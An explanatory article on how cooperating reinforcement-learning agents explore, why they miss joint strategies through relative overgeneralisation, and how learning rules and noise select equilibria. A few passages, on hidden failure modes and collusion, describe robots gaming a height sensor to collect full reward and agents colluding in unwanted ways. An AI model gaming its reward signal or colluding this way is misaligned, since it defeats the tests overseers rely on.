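# How cooperating learning agents explore, what they miss, and how hidden failures can be found

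## What cooperating agents search, and what a blind spot is

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and shifting towards the actions that brought more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a team of programs learns at once and shares one reward. The team can't try every combination of behaviours, so how it ends up acting depends on which combinations it happens to try and what it estimates from a limited number of trials. These also determine which good or dangerous possibilities stay undiscovered. Groups of agents built on language models face the same problem, though they search in other ways.

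### Two robots and a crate

Suppose two robots have to lift a crate together, one at each end. Each robot is an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Let each have three actions: lift, wait and step back. What the two do at the same moment, such as one lifting while the other waits, is a joint action. If both lift, the crate rises and the team scores +3. If only one lifts, the crate tips over and the team scores −6. Everything else scores 0. (The payoffs are those of an abstract game that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use to show how separate learners go wrong.)

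The robots have a shared reward, meaning that both receive the same score no matter which one was at fault. They also work under partial observation, because each camera covers one end of the crate and doesn't show the partner's grip. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed so far into an action, or into probabilities over actions. A joint policy, or joint strategy, consists of one policy for each agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) presents a formal model in which every agent acts on its own history, the joint action changes the state of the world, and the team collects one reward. The aim is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

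If n agents have k actions each, they have k to the power n joint actions at each step. With three actions each, two robots have 9 joint actions, five have 243 and ten have 59,049. A policy specifies an action for every history an agent might have seen. If each robot can observe just two things (crate level, crate tilted) and the task lasts three steps, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories, so each robot has 3 to the power 7, or 2,187, policies, and the pair has about 4.8 million. A fourth step raises the pair's total to roughly 200 trillion. For four agents with four actions, five observations and ten steps, Amato calculates that the number of joint policies has more than 23 million digits. Real learners sample only a tiny fraction of the possible policies, so what they find depends heavily on how they sample.

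### How agents explore

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks uniformly at random among all k actions. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the probability of the highest-valued action as 1 − ε + ε/k and that of each other action as ε/k. With ε at 0.1 and three actions, a robot that favours waiting lifts on about one step in 30. Two such robots lift together on about one step in 900, and they tip the crate over about 58 times in those 900 steps.

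When a policy consists of probabilities, designers often use an entropy bonus instead. Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. Three equally likely actions give 1.10, while a policy that puts 90 per cent on one action and 5 per cent on each of the other two gives 0.39. Designers add a multiple of H to the quantity the learner maximises, which discourages it from settling on one action too early. They may shrink the bonus as training goes on.

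Both methods add noise without regard to what the learner does not know. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this unintentional exploration and describes it as inefficient on hard tasks. It remains in use for decent reasons. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) points out that such methods assume little about the task, and that the random moves of epsilon-greedy do not depend on how learning is going. When exploration does depend on learning, poor estimates can steer the agent away from the evidence that would correct them.

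Optimism under uncertainty is more deliberate. Its standard form, the upper confidence bound, gives each action a score made of its average reward so far plus a bonus for having few trials:

score(a) = average(a) + c · √( ln t / n(a) )

Here t is the total number of trials, n(a) is the number of trials of action a, and c is a constant that sets the strength of the bonus. Suppose a robot has used a wide grip 100 times with 60 per cent success and a narrow grip 4 times with 50 per cent success. With c = 1, the wide grip scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the narrow grip scores 0.50 + 1.08 = 1.58, so the robot tries the narrow grip next. The narrow grip's bonus shrinks as the robot uses it more, and if that grip is worse, the robot drops it.

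This works well for a single learner facing fixed odds. In a team, however, n(a) counts only the robot's own actions, so a robot that has lifted a hundred times has a small bonus left for lifting, even if its partner stood idle every time. Counting joint actions would fix this problem but would require 59,049 separate counts for ten robots.

### Independent and centralised training

The crate robots can learn separately. In independent Q-learning, each keeps an estimate Q(h, a) of the total reward that follows if it takes action a after history h. After every step it nudges that estimate by a fraction α of the latest surprise:

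Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, h′ the history one step later, and γ a discount on later rewards. The partner appears nowhere in this formula. Each robot treats it as part of the environment, and so, as Amato shows, the estimate is an average over whatever the partner happened to do during training. The partner is learning too, which means the average keeps shifting, and older experience describes a partner that has since changed.

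In centralised training with decentralised execution, the most common arrangement according to Amato, the learning algorithm may use both robots' observations, both actions and even the true state of the simulator during training. During execution, each robot has only its own camera and policy. Access to both actions lets the algorithm value "both lift" separately from "one lifts", but it still has no data on a joint action that neither exploration nor chance produced.

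Agents built on language models have been trained on a great deal of text before they start the task, and many learn nothing further. Amato observes that the best-known systems, such as AutoGen and MetaGPT, optimise no reward and follow an interaction protocol that their designers wrote by hand. Variety in what these agents try comes mainly from sampling. The model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software draws one, so a plan to which the model gives a low probability seldom turns up, even if it is good.

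The other source of variety is the choice of whom to consult. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), for example, a prompt lists six candidates with how often the agent has chosen each and what reward followed, and the model replies with a number. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested this kind of choice with two peers, one right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50. Over 50 rounds, their agents, including GPT-5, mostly fixed on one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. The regret, or reward lost compared with always making the best choice, is at most five correct answers here, but it is worrying that the agents stopped checking.

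### The parts of a search regime

A search regime is everything that decides which joint strategies a team tries and keeps. Proposals come from random deviations or from a language model's sampling. The reward and the estimates built on it are then used to value each proposal, and errors can already enter at this step. For example, if the score measures only the height of the crate, a lift that cracks the contents can still get a perfect score.

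The update rule determines how much an agent changes its estimates after an unexpected result. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts them at the same rate whether the result was better or worse than expected. Hysteretic Q-learning, a variant that Amato describes, adjusts them more after better results, so that a partner's mistakes don't erase what the agent learned from a rare success. This can also lead the agent to overvalue an action that succeeded by luck.

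Partners also shape what an agent learns. A robot that has only ever worked with one other robot has values and habits fitted to that robot. Amato notes that if messages used no resources and arrived instantly and without noise, agents would do best to share every observation at every step, and the team would become a single learner controlling every agent. Real communication uses resources, so designers restrict who sends what to whom, and the team can't carry out any strategy that needs a missing message. Finally, training usually ends when the average reward levels off, which also happens when a team is stuck.

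Fixing one part may achieve nothing if another still prevents success. An excellent update rule is no use if the agents never perform the joint lift, and even if they perform it often, they may still come to prefer waiting.

### Three kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a set of situations or joint strategies that the search regime almost never visits, or visits but misjudges. In the simplest case, the team never tries the strategy. If the crate is replaced with a beam that ten robots must lift at once, and each robot lifts on one step in 30, all ten lift together about once in 590 trillion steps. The training record then holds no evidence for or against the full lift.

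A team can also try a strategy and misjudge it. If the two robots start by choosing at random, with probability 1/3 for each action, they lift together one step in nine, which gives them plenty of evidence about that outcome. But each robot judges its own action by the average result over everything its partner does. If the partner lifts with probability p, lifting is worth 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6, and waiting is worth −6p. Lifting is better only if p exceeds 2/5. At p = 1/3, lifting is worth −3 and waiting −2, so both robots move away from lifting, even though they have seen that lifting together works and it is their best joint action. Zhu and colleagues use the established name for this, relative overgeneralisation, which means preferring an action because it does tolerably well with randomly acting partners, although another is better with well-coordinated ones.

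In the remaining case, the team correctly judges how well a strategy works in training but never tests it under the conditions that matter. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) reserve the term "blind spot" for errors like this, caused by a mismatch between the training environment and the real world. Their example is a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. Its representation of a street is the same whether or not an ambulance is there, so on a real road it keeps driving when it should pull over, and further training in the simulator does not correct the error.

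Their formal definition counts a simulator state as a blind spot if the learned action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. One bad outcome is therefore enough to show that a state is a blind spot, but even a thousand safe outcomes can't rule it out, because they may all have come from streets without ambulances.

The condition missing from a test can be the presence of other agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one language model on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters created this mismatch deliberately, so the result shows how badly mismatched conventions can fail, but not how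 common they are. Each model followed its own convention correctly, so testing either one alone would have been unlikely to expose the problem.

### Missed opportunities and undetected dangers

A gap in coverage can hide a good strategy, a bad one or, quite often, both. If the robots have only ever carried crates level, they don't know that tilting a crate would get it through a narrow door and save a long detour, or that it would spill an open load. The team has to extrapolate to estimate how well tilting would work, and Manheim (2019) argues in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that learned approximations are most likely to depart from reality far from the data they came from. The robots will keep taking the detour forever if their estimate is too low, and will tilt a crate the first time somebody blocks the corridor if it is too high.

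The detour loses a little reward every day but triggers no alarm, because nobody has a better figure to compare it with. The spill does not reduce reward until it happens. Until then it is a hidden failure mode, a recurring way of going wrong that neither the designers nor the system's own tests have detected. A single demonstration can prove that a better strategy exists, but ruling out a dangerous one requires a claim about everything the team has not tried. Most untried joint actions are merely useless, so their number is a poor measure of risk.

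Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. Conflict is failure among agents with different but overlapping goals, where some could have done better without others doing worse. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when pricing programs keep prices high. They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and security weaknesses.

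Robots that never learn to lift together are an example of miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect to become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating. They think greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse, however. Their notion of collusion also covers teammates who share the same interests but whose joint behaviour is unwanted. For example, the two robots might discover that wedging the crate against a shelf makes the height sensor register a lift. They would be coordinating perfectly and collecting the full reward, so a test that measures only the score would pass them.

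## Why agents that explore separately miss joint strategies

Even with five robots on the beam instead of ten, a joint lift seldom happens by chance. If all five favour waiting and each still lifts independently on one step in 30, they all lift together on average once every 24 million steps or so (30⁵). At ten steps a second, one example of the right joint action would take about four weeks of non-stop trials.

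If the robots explored more, with all five acting at random on every step, they would lift together on average once in 243 steps, but on 210 of those steps some would lift while others didn't. With the original, rarer exploration, there are about 3.8 million of these failed attempts for every success. The ratio matters because a robot that learns separately keeps a single estimate of how good lifting is, and every failed attempt lowers it.

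### Averaging over partners who are still exploring

In the crate game from Zhu and colleagues, two robots start by acting at random. Waiting is then worth −2 on average and lifting −3, so both robots shift towards waiting. Each now has a partner who lifts less often, which makes lifting look even worse. By the time both lift on only one step in 30, lifting is worth −5.7 and waiting −0.2. The robots' learning alone has widened the gap from 1 to 5.5.

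The payoffs determine how reliable a partner has to be. Let a joint lift pay R, let a lone lift cost L, and let the partner lift with probability p. Lifting is worth pR − (1 − p)L and waiting is worth −pL, so lifting is better when

p > L / (R + 2L)

With R = 3 and L = 6, this gives the crate game's threshold of 2/5. With L = 3, the threshold is 1/3, which is exactly where random play starts. With no penalty, there is no threshold. A joint lift may still be rare, but the robots won't misjudge it.

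Researchers knew about this pattern long before deep learning. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, from 1998, has two agents with three actions each and these shared payoffs:

| | Second agent: a | Second agent: b | Second agent: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent: c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, the first agent's average payoffs are −6.3 for a, −5.7 for b and 1.7 for c. The second agent's are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore start with c and earn 5. The first agent then gains by switching to b, which pays 6, and after that the second agent gains by switching to b as well, which pays 7. They stop there, because to reach 11 they would have to both switch to a at the same time, and an agent that tries a alone receives −30. The pair has reached an equilibrium, a joint strategy from which no agent gains by deviating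 alone, but a better equilibrium exists.

The name "relative overgeneralisation" came later. Zhu and colleagues trace it to the neighbouring field of cooperative co-evolution, in which evolutionary algorithms breed the parts of a solution in separate populations and score each part alongside partners from the other populations. A part that does tolerably with many partners then scores higher than one that works well only with a particular partner.

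### Why small improvements lead the wrong way

Many modern learners don't pick the action with the highest average. They use policy gradients, which means that they change their action probabilities in small steps, in whatever direction raises the expected reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, show how this goes wrong in a game with two actions. If both agents choose a, the team earns 2, if both choose b it earns 1, and a mismatch earns nothing. Let p and q be the two agents' probabilities of choosing a. The expected reward is

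J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

If the first agent raises p slightly, J changes at the rate 3q − 1, which is negative when q is below 1/3. The same holds for the second agent when p is below 1/3. If both probabilities start below 1/3, they shrink to zero and the team ends up with J = 1.

If each agent departs slightly from the safe strategy by choosing a with a small probability ε, the reward is 1 − 2ε + 3ε². The loss is proportional to ε because either agent can cause a mismatch by deviating alone, while the gain is proportional to ε² because both must deviate at once. At ε = 0.01, the team loses 0.02 and gains 0.0003. Even if both agents raised ε together, the reward would fall until ε reached 1/3 and would not return to 1 until ε reached 2/3.

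A single controller choosing for both agents would have no such difficulty. It could move probability directly from "both b" to "both a" without passing through any mismatches, so every step would raise the reward. The starting point matters too, since two separate agents that began by choosing a half the time would also climb to 2. (With persistent noise agents can also jump out of a bad equilibrium eventually, though where they then spend most of their time depends on the learning rule.)

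The trap also exists in tasks that unfold over time. In a longer example from Zhang and colleagues, each agent can stay in a safe state that gives a reward of 1 per step or leave for a second state that gives none. If both agents are in the second state at the same time, they usually move on to a third, which gives each of them 10. A team whose agents always leave averages 6.18 per step, compared with 1.87 for a team whose agents always stay. But Zhang and colleagues prove that if both agents start with a low enough probability of leaving, gradient learning drives that probability to zero. This happens because an agent that leaves alone gives up its safe reward, and its partner almost never joins it.

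They also show that hidden information can stall an agent that could improve on its own. In their example, one agent moves an unseen marker left or right along three positions, and the team earns a reward unless the marker is in the middle. If the agent moves left half the time, the team earns 2/3 on average. The benefit of moving left when the marker is at one end cancels the harm of moving left when it is at the other, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Yet moving left a quarter of the time would earn 10/13 on average. This seems a weaker obstacle than the coordination trap, because the halfway point is a minimum and any noise in the gradient estimates would push the agent off it.

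Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong enough entropy bonus removes the false peaks. The proof requires the bonus to outweigh the curvature of the reward and every action to keep some minimum probability, and it applies to the sum of reward and bonus. In the two-action game, a bonus with weight 1 leaves a single peak, where each agent chooses action a about 80 per cent of the time and the team averages 1.33. If designers then shrank the bonus, the team's average would rise to 2.

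But the same method fails in the crate game. A strong bonus pushes each robot towards using its three actions equally, which means lifting a third of the time. That is below the threshold of 2/5, so the robots return to waiting as the bonus shrinks. Zhang and colleagues call strong entropy a remedy rather than a universal fix.

### When the random deviations have the wrong shape

The agents so far have chosen from a short list of actions, but a robot that sets a force or an angle has to choose a number. It commonly draws that number from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Learning can move, widen or narrow the curve but can't give it a second peak. In *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) built an environment in which agents with this limitation fail.

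Zhang, Balim and Li begin with a single agent. An action of 0 earns nothing, and the reward falls with the square of the distance from 0, except at two narrow bumps around −0.5 and +0.5, where it rises to about 0.2. Actions close to −0.5 also have up to a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to a reward of 20,000. The agent starts by drawing its actions from a bell curve centred on 0. In most of its samples, actions farther from the centre earn less, so each update narrows the curve, and a narrower curve yields even fewer samples near the bumps. Under their assumptions, they prove that the centre never moves and that the agent has at most a 45 per cent chance of ever finding the large reward.

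In the team version, n agents face copies of this problem, and they can reach the best state only if all of them succeed at once. The chance of reaching it is at most 0.45 to the power n, which is 20 per cent for two agents, 1.8 per cent for five and 0.03 per cent for ten. The proof fixes the starting curve, the batch size and the learning rate, and it assumes that each agent's estimates are accurate for every reward except those it hasn't yet discovered. The environment was designed to expose the weakness, so these figures don't predict results on ordinary tasks. But the mechanism did appear in the paper's two-agent experiment, where Gaussian agents stayed near zero return throughout training, while agents that could use a distribution of any shape found the high-reward strategy and came close to the optimum.

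Zhang, Balim and Li propose diffusion policies for practical use. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an action remains, and it can give high probability to several separate actions. To train it, the algorithm draws candidate actions from the current policy, gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated value, and fits the model to the weighted candidates. The method had the best average return on seven of eight simulated tasks, with three training runs per task. On one combat task from the StarCraft benchmark, it scored 2.00, near the maximum, while the best competing method scored 0.86. When they replaced the diffusion model with a Gaussian and kept the rest of the algorithm, the return plateaued at about 0.65. This comparison is the most convincing evidence because it isolates the effect of the distribution's shape.

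A better-shaped distribution does not remove relative overgeneralisation. This algorithm's weights come from each agent's average over its partners' current behaviour, and it is guaranteed to converge only to an approximate equilibrium, such as both robots waiting in the crate game. Diffusion policies, like novelty bonuses, can produce more joint lifts, but lifting is still worth −3 with a partner who acts at random.

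### Learning from the best outcomes

Another group of methods changes how an agent responds to disappointing results. An ordinary Q-learner gives good and bad surprises equal weight. Distributed Q-learning, an optimistic method, updates its estimate only after good ones, because a bad result may be a partner's fault, while the best result shows what the action can achieve when the partner acts well. In the crate game, the estimate for lifting then rises towards +3 as joint lifts occur, the estimate for waiting stays near 0, and both robots learn to lift.

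Hysteretic learning is a compromise between the two, with its higher rate α for good surprises and its lower rate β for bad ones. If the partner lifts with probability p, the estimate Q for lifting settles where the upward and downward pushes balance:

α p (3 − Q) = β (1 − p)(Q + 6)

With β at a tenth of α and a partner who acts at random, the learned value of lifting settles at +1.5 and that of waiting at about −0.3, so the robots move towards lifting. The partner has to lift only about 16 per cent of the time for this to happen, compared with 40 per cent under ordinary learning. However, if the robots have already settled on waiting and each lifts on only one step in 30, they are still below the threshold and will continue to favour waiting.

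A lenient learning agent keeps a "temperature" for each action in each situation, which starts high and falls as the agent gains experience. While the temperature is high, the agent ignores most results that are worse than expected. Once it has fallen, the agent learns in the ordinary way. Partners therefore have a limited period in which to become reliable. If both robots are lifting more than 2/5 of the time when that period ends, ordinary averaging will keep them lifting; otherwise they go back to waiting. Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) object in *Negotiated Reasoning* that lenient methods have too many settings to tune and do not suit complex environments.

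Learners using any of the three methods can mistake a lucky action for a good one. Suppose the robots have a fourth option, a sharp tug on the crate, which jolts the height sensor and scores +12 on one try in ten but −2 on the other nine, whatever the partner does. A tug scores −0.6 on average, but an optimistic learner's estimate climbs towards 12, and a hysteretic learner's, with β at a tenth of α, settles at about 5.4. Both exceed the 3 that a joint lift scores, so the robots will keep tugging. A lenient learner eventually corrects its estimate, but only by giving up its protection against partners' mistakes.

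Tuning can't fully resolve this, because a separate learner can't tell whether a mixture of high and low rewards comes from a partner or from chance. With β at half of α, the hysteretic estimate for a tug drops to about 0.5. But in the original three-action game with a random partner, the same setting gives estimates that settle at −1.5 for lifting and −1.2 for waiting, so the robots again prefer waiting to lifting.

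Zhu and colleagues take the optimistic idea further with MaxMax Q-learning, or MMQ. In tasks with many steps, a partner's choice affects the next state as well as the immediate reward. Each agent therefore trains two networks to predict a low and a high estimate (the 5th and 95th percentiles) for every feature of the state that follows its own action. It samples possible next states from this range, adds the one that actually occurred, and updates towards the best of them:

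target = max over s′ of [ R(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the current state, s′ is a possible next state and R is a learned estimate of the reward. The inner maximum selects the agent's best next action, and taking the outer maximum amounts to assuming that the partners acted in the most helpful way. A wider range of next states is more likely to include the best outcome but takes more samples to search.

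Zhu and colleagues ran each method eight times per task. The table shows some of their average returns with 95 per cent confidence intervals. Higher returns are better.

| Task | Independent learning | Hysteretic learning | MMQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents enter a target together, penalty of 0.2 for entering alone | −30.91 ± 12.78 | −19.12 ± 1.56 | −15.66 ± 1.75 |
| Same task, penalty of 0.5 | −60.25 ± 0.07 | −50.12 ± 13.24 | −18.01 ± 2.24 |
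| Two agents find a small central region | 14.67 ± 4.61 | 19.47 ± 0.17 | 19.55 ± 0.16 |
| Five agents find a small central region | 13.94 ± 4.27 | 16.02 ± 3.97 | 20.44 ± 0.11 |
| Two agents visit one target, then enter another together | −295.31 ± 9.75 | −233.55 ± 53.21 | −215.09 ± 59.97 |

Hysteretic learning nearly matches MMQ when the penalty is small and there are two agents, but it falls behind with a larger penalty or more agents. The tiny interval for independent learning at the higher penalty suggests that all eight runs got stuck in the same way. In the last task, the intervals for hysteretic learning and MMQ overlap widely, so it's unclear which performs better.

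In principle, MMQ has the same problem with luck. Its derivation assumes a deterministic environment, in which only the partners' choices can make the same action lead to different states. If chance also affects the outcome, the best next state may be one that no partner can bring about. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of the central-region task with random transitions and rewards, and report that MMQ still beat the other methods. Moderate noise therefore does not necessarily make MMQ fail, although a rare and very large false reward, like the one from tugging, would be a harsher test.

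### Settling on a joint action

Estimating the value of each joint action separately would let agents distinguish the effects of chance from those of their partners' actions. The average for "both lift" includes only occasions when both robots lifted, so any remaining variation comes from chance and will average out over more trials. Centralised training makes such estimates possible, but the agents may still use them badly. Wei, Wicke and colleagues (2018), in *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning*, found this weakness in MADDPG, a popular method with a central estimate of joint value. To improve one agent's policy, MADDPG combines that agent's action with partners' actions from a store of past experience, so the policy update again averages over partners' old behaviour.

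Wei and colleagues tested their method on a game in which two agents each choose a number. The reward surface has a broad hill with a peak of 0 and a narrow hill with a peak of 10, and from almost everywhere the slope leads up the broad hill. In 50 runs, MADDPG never reached the higher peak, whereas their method reached it in 72 per cent. With their method, each agent learns a distribution over joint actions, draws one, and carries out its own part. The distribution starts wide, so the agents sample many combinations, and later narrows to the best one found. Wei and colleagues tested only this single-state game, and they warn that joint actions become much harder to model as the number of agents grows.

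Agents that know the value of every joint action can still fail to agree on one. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and do equally well whichever goes first. If each separately picks one of the two good plans at random, half the time both will go or both will wait. Sheng and colleagues call this executed relative overgeneralisation. In the perceived kind, an agent trains with a wrong model of its partners. They prove that a team avoids both kinds if every agent's model of the others matches their optimal behaviour during training and their actual choices during execution.

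Their method, Stein variational negotiated reasoning, tries to meet this condition by having the agents revise their proposals in a fixed order. Each starts with a random proposed action. In every round, agent i sees the current proposals of the agents before it and adjusts its own:

u_i ← u_i + ε φ_i(u_1, …, u_i)

Here u_i is the agent's proposal, ε is a small step size and φ_i is the direction of the change. It points towards actions with a higher joint value, given the earlier agents' proposals. The algorithm runs many sets of proposals in parallel, and φ_i also keeps these sets apart so that they don't all gather on the same peak. A neural network then learns to produce the result of many rounds in one pass.

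Sheng and colleagues compared their negotiated method with others on a three-agent version of the two-hill game, in which the higher peak is again worth 10. When the higher hill was fairly wide, the negotiated method scored 9.60, lenient learning 9.54 and Multiagent Soft Q-Learning 8.92. When they halved the hill's width, the negotiated method scored 9.71 and every other method scored below zero. In another task, two particles had to reach a landmark together, and each of four agents controlled one direction of one particle's movement. The negotiated method scored 4.76, and no other method averaged above zero.

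These tasks are small and simulated, and the method requires centralised training. During execution, the agents must also share the random numbers they use to generate their actions. The proof of optimality assumes that the agents can evaluate joint strategies accurately, but in practice they have to learn the joint values from experience. Five robots that have never lifted the beam together may therefore negotiate and still agree to wait.

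## How noise and learning rules select an equilibrium

If each of the five robots always has some chance of taking every action, they will eventually lift the beam together, but they will also eventually leave any equilibrium they reach. The random deviations that let a team escape a bad equilibrium can also knock it out of a good one. Exploring for longer helps only if the team then spends most of its time in the better equilibrium, which depends on the rewards and the learning rule.

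### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each earns 4. A hunter who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns 0. Unlike the crate robots, the hunters have separate rewards. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, though both hunters prefer the first. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only if p exceeds 3/4.

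The risk-dominant equilibrium is for both players to hunt hare, which is safer when each is unsure what the other will do. Against a partner who picks at random, stag earns 2 and hare earns 3. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) gives the general test for games with two players and two actions. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies together what each player would lose by being the only one to switch, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter loses 3 by switching from hare and 1 by switching from stag, so the products are 9 for hare and 1 for stag.

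### Log-linear learning

The economist Lawrence Blume introduced a simple model of noisy choice, log-linear learning, in 1993. At each step the process picks one agent at random to revise its action, while the others repeat their last ones. The chosen agent works out the reward U(a) that each of its actions would earn against what the others are currently doing. It then draws an action with probability

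P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′))

where the sum runs over all its actions. The constant β is the inverse noise. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it picks the best reply.

At β = 5, a hunter whose partner hunts stag switches to hare about once in 149 revisions, while one whose partner hunts hare switches to stag about once in 3.3 million. After either switch, the next hunter to revise nearly always matches the other, which either undoes the switch or completes it. On average, the pair takes about 300 revisions to go from both hunting stag to both hunting hare, and about 6.6 million to go back.

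The stag hunt is a potential game, which gives a shortcut for calculating how much time the pair spends on each joint action. In a potential game, when one agent changes its action, a single function Φ of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. Here Φ is 3 when both hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 when they differ. For example, if both are hunting hare and one switches to stag, that hunter loses 3 and Φ falls from 3 to 0. In such games the long-run share of time spent on a joint action is proportional to e^(βΦ), as Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) explain in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*. At β = 5 the weights are about 3,269,017 for hare, 148 for stag and 1 for each mismatch, so the hunters spend 0.99995 of their time on hare, the worse equilibrium.

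No noise level makes the pair hunt stag more than a quarter of the time. The pair reaches that share at β = 0, where it spends equal time on each of the four joint actions. At β = 1, it spends 11 per cent of its time hunting stag and 81 per cent hunting hare.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, analyses a slightly different stag hunt, in which a lone stag hunter earns 1. The potentials are then 0 for hare, −1 for stag and −2 for a mismatch, and the hare equilibrium has the same probability, 0.99995, at β = 10. The results match because the ratio between the probabilities of the two equilibria depends on β multiplied by the gap in potential, which is 10 × 1 in this game and 5 × 2 in the earlier one. Garrido-Merchán concludes that more samples, a larger network or a better learning rate won't stop agents from settling on hare. Methods such as leniency and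 hysteresis can, because they change how an agent compares its actions.

### Rare mistakes in a population

Other researchers reached the same equilibrium through different models. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studied a finite population in which strategies spread according to their current success and individuals occasionally change strategy at random. It found that in symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, a large population ends up at the risk-dominant one in the long run. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players choose the best reply to incomplete information about past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time. Young calls such an equilibrium stochastically stable.

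Suppose 100 hunters meet in random pairs and tend to adopt whichever choice is earning more. If all of them hunt hare, about 75 have to try stag at the same time before stag earns more. If all of them hunt stag, about 25 simultaneous mistakes make hare the better choice. If each hunter makes a mistake with small probability ε, the first event has probability of order ε⁷⁵ and the second of order ε²⁵. Reducing ε makes both rarer, but the switch from hare to stag becomes rarer much faster.

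This assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both equilibria. If hunters made mistakes one time in ten when hunting hare but less than about one time in 1,000 when hunting stag, stag would be the harder equilibrium to leave. A team could therefore favour a good equilibrium by exploring less when its reward is high, but it would need to know which rewards count as high.

### When the whole team shares one reward

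If the hunters pool their catch and each receives the average, both still earn 4 when they hunt stag together and 3 when they both hunt hare, but a mismatch gives each of them 1.5. When all agents have the same reward, that reward is the potential, so log-linear learning with little noise favours the best joint action. At β = 5, the pair spends 99.3 per cent of its time hunting stag. Pooling also lowers the probability of the partner hunting stag above which a hunter does better by hunting stag too, from 3/4 to 3/8.

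Garrido-Merchán tells people who build cooperative teams that independent learners who keep exploring select the equilibrium most robust to a partner's mistakes, not the best one. That is true of hunters with separate rewards, but pooling the rewards reverses the result even when the learning rule stays the same.

The crate robots also share a reward, so log-linear learning would favour the joint lift, even though independent Q-learners settle on waiting. A log-linear learner compares its actions against what its partner is doing now, rather than against an average of the partner's past behaviour, and the partner keeps doing the same thing until one of them revises its action. If one robot lifts alone by mistake, the other therefore has a chance to discover that joining in would raise the reward from −6 to +3.

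The result depends on the robots taking turns. At β = 1, robots that revise their actions one at a time lift the crate together 83 per cent of the time and tip it over 0.04 per cent of the time. If both revise at every step, each responding to the other's previous action, they lift it together 70 per cent of the time and tip it over 28 per cent of the time.

Log-linear learning also requires each agent to know what its other actions would have earned, which ordinary trial and error does not reveal. Maddux and colleagues show that a variant in which an agent compares only two actions per round has a similar guarantee, and that small errors in the rewards do little harm.

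### How long the team has to wait

To get from waiting to the joint lift, one robot has to lift alone first, which lowers the reward from 0 to −6. The probability that a robot takes this step shrinks roughly as e^(−6β), so each increase of 1 in β makes the time until this happens about 400 times longer.

| Inverse noise β | Long-run share of time on the joint lift | Average revisions before the first joint lift | Time at ten revisions a second |
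|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 84 | 8 seconds |
| 1 | 83% | 1,600 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 99.0% | 650,000 | 18 hours |
| 3 | 99.95% | 260 million | 10 months |

More noise gets the robots to the joint lift sooner, but they stay there less reliably. At β = 5 they take about 135,000 years on average to reach it, so nobody would observe the long-run distribution, in which they spend almost all their time on the joint lift.

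Early work on stochastic stability did not establish how long selection would take. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) gives general bounds on this time. If two equally good equilibria are separated by a drop of size L in the potential, the time to approach the long-run distribution grows at least in proportion to e^(βL). But if each agent has one action that is best whatever the others do, the time stays below a limit that does not depend on β, because no agent has to accept a loss on the way to equilibrium.

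The time also depends on which agents interact. Auletta and colleagues found much shorter times when agents on a ring coordinate only with their neighbours than when everyone coordinates with everyone else. *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012) shows that in coordination games on networks, the time still grows with β when all the agents revise at once.

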